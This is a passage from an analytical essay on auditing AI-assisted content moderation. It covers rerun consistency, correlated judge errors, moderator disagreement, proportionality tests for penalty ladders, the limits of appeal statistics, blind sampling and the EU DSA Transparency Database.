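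Sunkavalli's essays show the same thing. One or two runs per essay were enough for each model to reproduce its own scores well, but more runs didn't bring the scores closer to the human ones. Repetition makes a score more precise but doesn't remove its bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. That is a useful guide to how many runs a stable result takes, but the 50-run result can itself be wrong.

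Repeated runs aren't fully independent, either. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlated across repeated runs of one model, where 1 means that the runs always fail together. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on one hard test from 46.3% to 48.2%. Voting also removed only part of the batch effect in Xie and Alanwar's study, where more than half of the flips remained after majority votes over nine orders of the same batch.

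Using different models helps somewhat more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The ten models therefore gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single model outperformed the panel.

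To remove bias, the forum needs cases whose answers it already knows. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to measure how harsh each model was, then corrected its other scores. Before correction, 56% of all the essays were passed by human graders but failed by one harsh model. The correction cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the humans had failed, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. A forum could similarly adjust its written anchor cases if the model grades too harshly overall. That won't help a member whose slang the model misreads, because her posts need a different correction from everyone else's.

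Repeated runs are still useful for finding doubtful cases. If five runs split three to two, the forum can send the post to a moderator instead of issuing a strike. But a unanimous vote doesn't mean the post is safe to handle automatically, since the model would misread the member's slang the same way in nearly every run.

### How often human moderators disagree

Moderators aren't consistent either, so the forum needs to measure how often its human moderators disagree before it sets a consistency target for the model. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million logged moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, all from before the release of ChatGPT. About one in seven of those actions belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment or post.

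Much of this disagreement came from people correcting crude software. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One keyword filter for transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren".

Disagreement among people is harder to measure from these logs. In the paper's figures, only 8% of the disputed sequences began and ended with a human, but 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases with no bot involved. These figures are hard to reconcile, and they imply that purely human disputes account for anywhere from about 1% to 7% of all actions. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator reviews the case and acts. The communities were also mostly political or controversial.

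Trolling, harassment and hate speech made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while formatting rules caused few disputes. When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 more days of experience. The best of six language models, a version of Llama, scored 0.61 out of 1 at predicting the final outcome of undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 for disputed ones. Guessing would score around 0.5. All six models are now old and saw each comment without its thread, so newer models with more context may do better.

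Current models agree with each other fairly well. Majumdar and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, which adjusts for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 when they followed the written policy, and Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 scored 0.82 when they learned from examples. Agreement was higher on other posts. Each model kept 95% to 96% of its decisions when the researchers changed how much of the policy they gave it.

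The share of unchanged decisions can stay high even when enforcement changes a lot, because most posts break no rule. If a model that flagged 8% of posts now flags only half of those, 96% of its decisions are unchanged, but half of the posts that used to lead to a penalty no longer do. The forum should report changed decisions among flagged posts separately.

The researchers who labeled the posts agreed well on whether a post was safe, with a kappa of 0.813 (kappa measures agreement, adjusted for chance). But when two of them chose the better decision on posts where Gemma and Qwen disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27, so human judgements may offer little guidance on the posts where models differ.

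A target such as "95% agreement with moderators" makes little sense on its own. If two moderators who decide separately agree on 88% of cases, a model that agrees with one of them 95% of the time may just be copying that person's habits. The forum should measure how often its moderators agree with each other, then check whether the model agrees with each of them about as often. On cases that moderators find clear, the forum can require nearly perfect agreement.

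Disputed cases need a different standard because no answer is obviously right. Even so, a member shouldn't get a strike just because the model was run again or a comma was moved. If the model's judgement changes in this way, the forum can remove the post without a strike while moderators discuss it. Once they decide, they can add the case to the written anchors so that the next member who posts something similar gets the same result.

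## Testing whether penalties are proportionate

A proportionate penalty has to fit the gravity of the violation and the member's record, and be no heavier than its purpose needs. The rerun and rewording tests check only for consistency, so a system that bans everyone for every violation would pass them. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) objected that uniform penalties are too harsh to reform well-intentioned offenders and too lenient to deter persistent ones.

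### Order and fit

If two members have the same record, the one with the graver violation should never get the lighter penalty. If two members commit equally grave violations, the one with the worse record shouldn't get off more lightly either. On the invented forum, code looks up each penalty in a table, so penalties can get out of order only if the table is wrong or someone departs from it. The risk is greater when a model picks the penalty itself. Here are the penalties that such a model might give most often on a second forum with the same points and rungs:

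| Points before the violation | Low severity | Moderate severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warning | 24 hours | Warning |
| 3 | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
| 6 | Warning | 30 days | Ban |

Two penalties are out of order. In the top row, a member with a clean record gets a 24-hour suspension for a moderate violation, such as mocking someone, but only a warning for a high-severity one, such as publishing someone's phone number. In the low-severity column, a member with 3 points gets a 24-hour suspension for an insult, while a member with 6 points gets only a warning.

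A system that bans everyone passes this test too, since equal penalties are never out of order. So the forum also needs to measure fit by calculating the share of penalties outside the range its rules allow. Under the first forum's rules, a moderate violation by someone with no points brings a warning, so the 24-hour suspension in the top row is too harsh. The order test can't detect that, because a harsher penalty for a more serious violation is in the right order.

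If 45 of 1,000 penalties are too light and 15 are too harsh, 6% are disproportionate. The forum should report the two numbers separately, because a new model could reverse them and leave the total at 6%. It should also report unjustified bans separately, because a simple count gives a ban in place of a 30-day suspension the same weight as a 24-hour suspension in place of a warning. The formula in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* is only slightly better at distinguishing these errors.

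Neither test shows that the rules themselves are reasonable. A forum whose rules required a ban for every insult could get a perfect score on both. The forum would have to run an experiment like the ones on Roblox to find out whether a lighter penalty would work as well.

### Skipped steps and unequal ban rates

Suppose the forum permanently bans 400 members in a year, and 60 of those bans skip steps. Reviewers then look at the 60 cases without knowing which penalty was given and choose a penalty themselves.

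| Ground for skipping steps | Bans | Reviewers would also ban |
|---|---|---|
| Account made only for spam | 35 | 35 |
| Threat of violence | 15 | 11 |
| Earlier warnings failed | 10 | 5 |

Overall, 85% of the bans survive review, but only half of the bans for failed warnings do, so the forum should tighten its criteria for those first. It should also track how often it skips steps. If the share jumps from 15% to 30% just after a model update, the new model is probably grading posts more severely. Reviewers also need a sample of high-severity violations that stayed on the ladder, because a threat that the model graded too low won't appear among the 60.

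The last test compares groups of members whose conduct is similar. It is difficult to measure conduct without relying on the model's own strikes. Suppose reviewers read the posts of 200 members who write in one dialect and 200 who write in another, and find about the same number of real violations in both groups. If the forum banned 8 members of one group and 24 of the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000. A designer who instead compared members with ten recorded points would find that the forum bans all of them in both groups, and would miss the bias because it entered earlier, when the model issued false strikes.

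### Why appeal results mislead

Counting wrongful bans through appeals may take less work, but it misses any among members who don't appeal. Suppose the forum bans 1,000 members, 100 of them appeal and 40 win. The reversal rate is 40%, but nobody has reviewed the other 900 bans. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the forum could have wrongly banned anywhere from 40 members (4%) to 940 (94%).

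The reversal rate can also change while the bans stay the same. If the forum hides the appeal form, perhaps only the 20 most determined people find it and 16 of them win. The reversal rate doubles to 80%, although the model is no worse than before.

The lower limit can still show that a platform has missed its own target. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, explain how in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a purely theoretical paper. In their example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3%, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. Those reversals alone amount to a 4.7% error rate, so the platform has missed its target even if every removal that nobody appealed was correct. The conclusion fails only if more than 36.2% of the reversals weren't real admissions of error, for example because the platform restored posts as a favor. The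 platform can also detect the miss before all appeals are decided, once reversals pass about 30,000.

The method works only if the reversals concern the same million removals and the second review applies the same standard to the same evidence. A wrongful ban like Athenia Rodney's wouldn't count if Meta learned only on appeal that hackers had seized the account. Excluding such bans makes sense for checking whether a model applied the rules correctly to the evidence it had, but it leaves out some of the worst mistakes from the user's point of view. If the reversals stay below the target, the platform has learned nothing about the people who didn't appeal.

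### A random sample reviewed blind

To estimate how many bans are wrong, the forum has to draw a random sample from all of them, whether or not the member appealed. The number of cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 cases. If 23 of those bans turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%, which is far more informative than 4% to 94%.

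A margin of 1 point would take four times as many cases. A forum with only 1,000 bans needs about 314, because the sample is a large part of the whole. At ten minutes each, 456 cases take one reviewer 76 hours. The forum can spread the work over a year by reviewing 38 cases a month, which also lets it review them before it deletes the text.

Reviewers should see the post, its thread, the rules and the member's record, but not the model's finding, the penalty or the result of any appeal. The forum should also mix in cases that ended in a lighter penalty or none, or the reviewers will soon realize that every case ended in a ban.

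Reviewers' own mistakes can substantially distort the estimated rate of wrongful bans, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Suppose 5% of bans are wrong, and reviewers recognize 80% of those but also mistakenly judge 5% of the justified bans to be wrong. They will report an error rate of 8.75% (0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%), and more than half of the bans they classify as wrongful will have been justified.

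### Who decides when reviewers disagree

Having two reviewers decide each case separately shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. If both reject 14 of the 456 bans and just one of them rejects another 23, the error rate is 3% by the lenient count, which includes only the bans both rejected, and 8% by the strict count, which includes all 37. The forum should publish both. For permanent bans, I would use the strict count to decide whether the system is good enough, because nobody should lose an account over a case that a careful reviewer would have decided differently.

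A majority vote would produce a single number, but it would depend on who sits on the panel. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Of the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39%, more than any other racial group.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20, with one randomly chosen member deciding each comment, and measured how much of the toxicity each group perceived would disappear. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the team. Deciding by a majority vote of five didn't remove the effect, and raised that threshold to roughly 70%.

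These respondents gave their own opinions rather than applying a platform's rules, so trained reviewers with written examples would probably differ less. The study also measured protection from toxic comments, not wrongful penalties, and a team that removes more comments protects some people at the expense of others. Still, the results suggest that a panel drawn from one part of the membership could approve a penalty system that much of the forum finds too harsh or too lenient.

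The forum could draw reviewers from different parts of its membership and record why they disagree. If they disagree about what happened, they need more context. If they agree on the facts but not on whether the post deserved a ban, the rule is unclear, and the members should settle what it means before the forum bans anyone else under it. Some reviewers should also come from outside the moderation team. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the measured error rate can look excellent when the model, the appeal staff and the auditors all misread the rules in the same way.

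### What the European database leaves out

Outsiders usually can't run these tests because they don't have the cases. Their largest public source is the European Union's Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. Online platforms send it a version of the reasons they have to give users. According to Brandes, it listed more than 4.7 billion of these statements on November 16, 2026.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what a statement can contain. For account penalties, a platform chooses between "suspended" and "terminated", and can add an end date and whether the account was private or for business. It must also choose a category for the violation and indicate how far the decision was automated. There are no fields for the severity grade, earlier strikes, skipped steps or the outcome of an appeal. Each statement has its own identifier but doesn't include one for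 the user, so nobody can connect two penalties against the same person.

If the forum had to file its decisions, the record of Marek's ban after three violations could look identical to that of someone banned for posting a single phone number. The platform could explain the difference in a 5,000-character text field, but no field is specifically for that explanation.

Researchers can still count terminations by category and work out how long suspensions last, but the European Commission's Research API, a search tool for this purpose, covers only the last six months.

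The category is a poor substitute for a severity grade. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the 17 categories overlap. One covers any "other violation" of a platform's terms, and its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which also appear under the protection of minors. Since every forbidden post violates the terms, a platform can often choose between two accurate labels. The legal ground doesn't help much either, because nearly all statements give the same one. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, found that 99.8% of 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 cited the platform's own terms rather than the law.

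#### Instagram's two sets of numbers

The database may not even give a reliable count of bans. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared the account terminations in Instagram's transparency reports with those in the database for the same periods:

| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | 41% fewer |
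| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | 30% fewer |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | 28% more |

Instagram's reports refer to account "terminations" while its database entries refer to "restrictions", so the two may count different things, and the gap doesn't show that Instagram hid any bans. Instagram's auditor also found that the company had no fully standardized process for reconciling them. But the gap is large enough to distort any error rate. For the second period, the same number of overturned bans would give a rate 70% higher with the database's count than with Instagram's own.

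Other entries are doubtful too. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but no fully automated actions in the database. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) notes that several early studies found gaps in platforms' compliance and problems with the database's structure.

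Published accuracy figures are also hard to compare. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6%. Agarwal and colleagues observe that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an indicator of accuracy but doesn't define the term or make them set a target in advance. Without a target, the researchers' test of successful appeals has no benchmark for the reversals.

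### What professional auditors check

The largest platforms in the EU must also hire independent auditors, who can see records that the public can't. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, examined how these auditors chose their samples. EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250. If it found an exception, it tested at least 15 more. Zalando's auditor, Deloitte, tested 16 notices.

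A sample of 25 bans is much too small to measure the rate of wrongful bans. If 5% of all bans were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no wrongful bans 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). A sample with no errors is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 11%. The upper limit is also about 11% if one of the 25 bans is wrong and the next 15 checked are correct.

EY used these samples to check whether items had a required property, such as being valid or complete. That may be enough to find out whether a platform sends notices at all. But the reports don't list the properties EY checked, so readers can't tell whether anyone considered if penalties were fair.

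Sekwenz, Gsenger and their co-authors recommend drawing separate samples for different languages, risks and types of content. Two people would judge each item, and a team of experts would settle disagreements. They also suggest sampling whole accounts, including some that the platform hasn't treated as repeat offenders. Sampling whole accounts would suit an enforcement ladder because an auditor could check whether each strike was right and whether the penalties rose according to the rules.

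### An order test on Twitter

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran something like the order test without a platform's help. They started from nearly all public tweets posted on September 21, 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Native speakers of eight languages labeled a sample of 540,000 under Twitter's hate-speech policy, with three people judging each tweet. Five months later, they checked which tweets and accounts were still there.

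About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended 8.4% of the users who posted them. Violent hate speech was no more likely to disappear than other hate speech. By contrast, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

If Twitter had been giving heavier penalties for more serious violations, violent hate should have disappeared more often, so Twitter appears to have failed the order test. However, violent hate was so rare (about one tweet in 4,000) that the study could have detected only a large difference. Some tweets may have disappeared because users deleted them. The researchers also didn't know each user's earlier strikes, so they couldn't compare users with the same record.

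Twitter may never have judged most of these tweets. A forum that tests only the penalties it imposed would miss this kind of failure, so it should also sample unpunished posts. Random sampling alone would be inefficient, since only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful and a sample of 456 would contain about one. Automated detectors were bad at identifying hateful tweets, but they gave about half of them scores in the top 3.2%. Reviewers would find about 20 hateful tweets in a sample of 456 from that group. They would still need to sample some posts from the remaining 96.8%, which contains the other half.

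Repeating the study would be harder now, because the platform ended free access to its data in 2023.

### What Bluesky publishes

Bluesky publishes more about its graduated sanctions than many platforms do. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counts 13,192 temporary suspensions, of which 69% lasted a day, 29% three days and 2% a week. It also took down 2.08 million accounts, more than 150 for every temporary suspension. That ratio is less alarming than it looks for a system of graduated sanctions, because most of the takedowns were for spam, impersonation and similar deception, where warnings make little sense. Another 14,659 permanent removals were for returning after a ban.

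The report doesn't show how many of the other users received lighter penalties first. Bluesky introduced its four severity levels only in November 2025 and promises figures on severity for 2026.

Bluesky's rules contradict each other on critical violations. In one passage, a critical violation leads to permanent removal on the first offense, but in another, the strike system allows "up to 4 critical violations" before a permanent suspension. Until Bluesky decides which rule applies, nobody can test whether its penalties for critical violations fit its rules, and a moderator could defend either a ban or a second chance.

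Bluesky reports that 267,509 users filed at least one appeal and that a person reviewed every appeal, but it doesn't report how many succeeded. Without that number, outsiders don't even have a minimum count of mistakes. Most decisions do go unchallenged, as Bluesky infers from the small number of appeals, but they could still be wrong. Most appeals were about labels on posts rather than suspensions, and users had to send an email to contest a deleted post.

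The invented forum could let outsiders check much more without showing them any posts. It could publish a table of penalties by severity and record, with the number of members in each cell, and list how often it skipped steps and why. It could set its target for wrongful bans before the year starts, then report what the blind reviewers found and how many cases they read. It should merge cells with only a few members so nobody can identify Marek.
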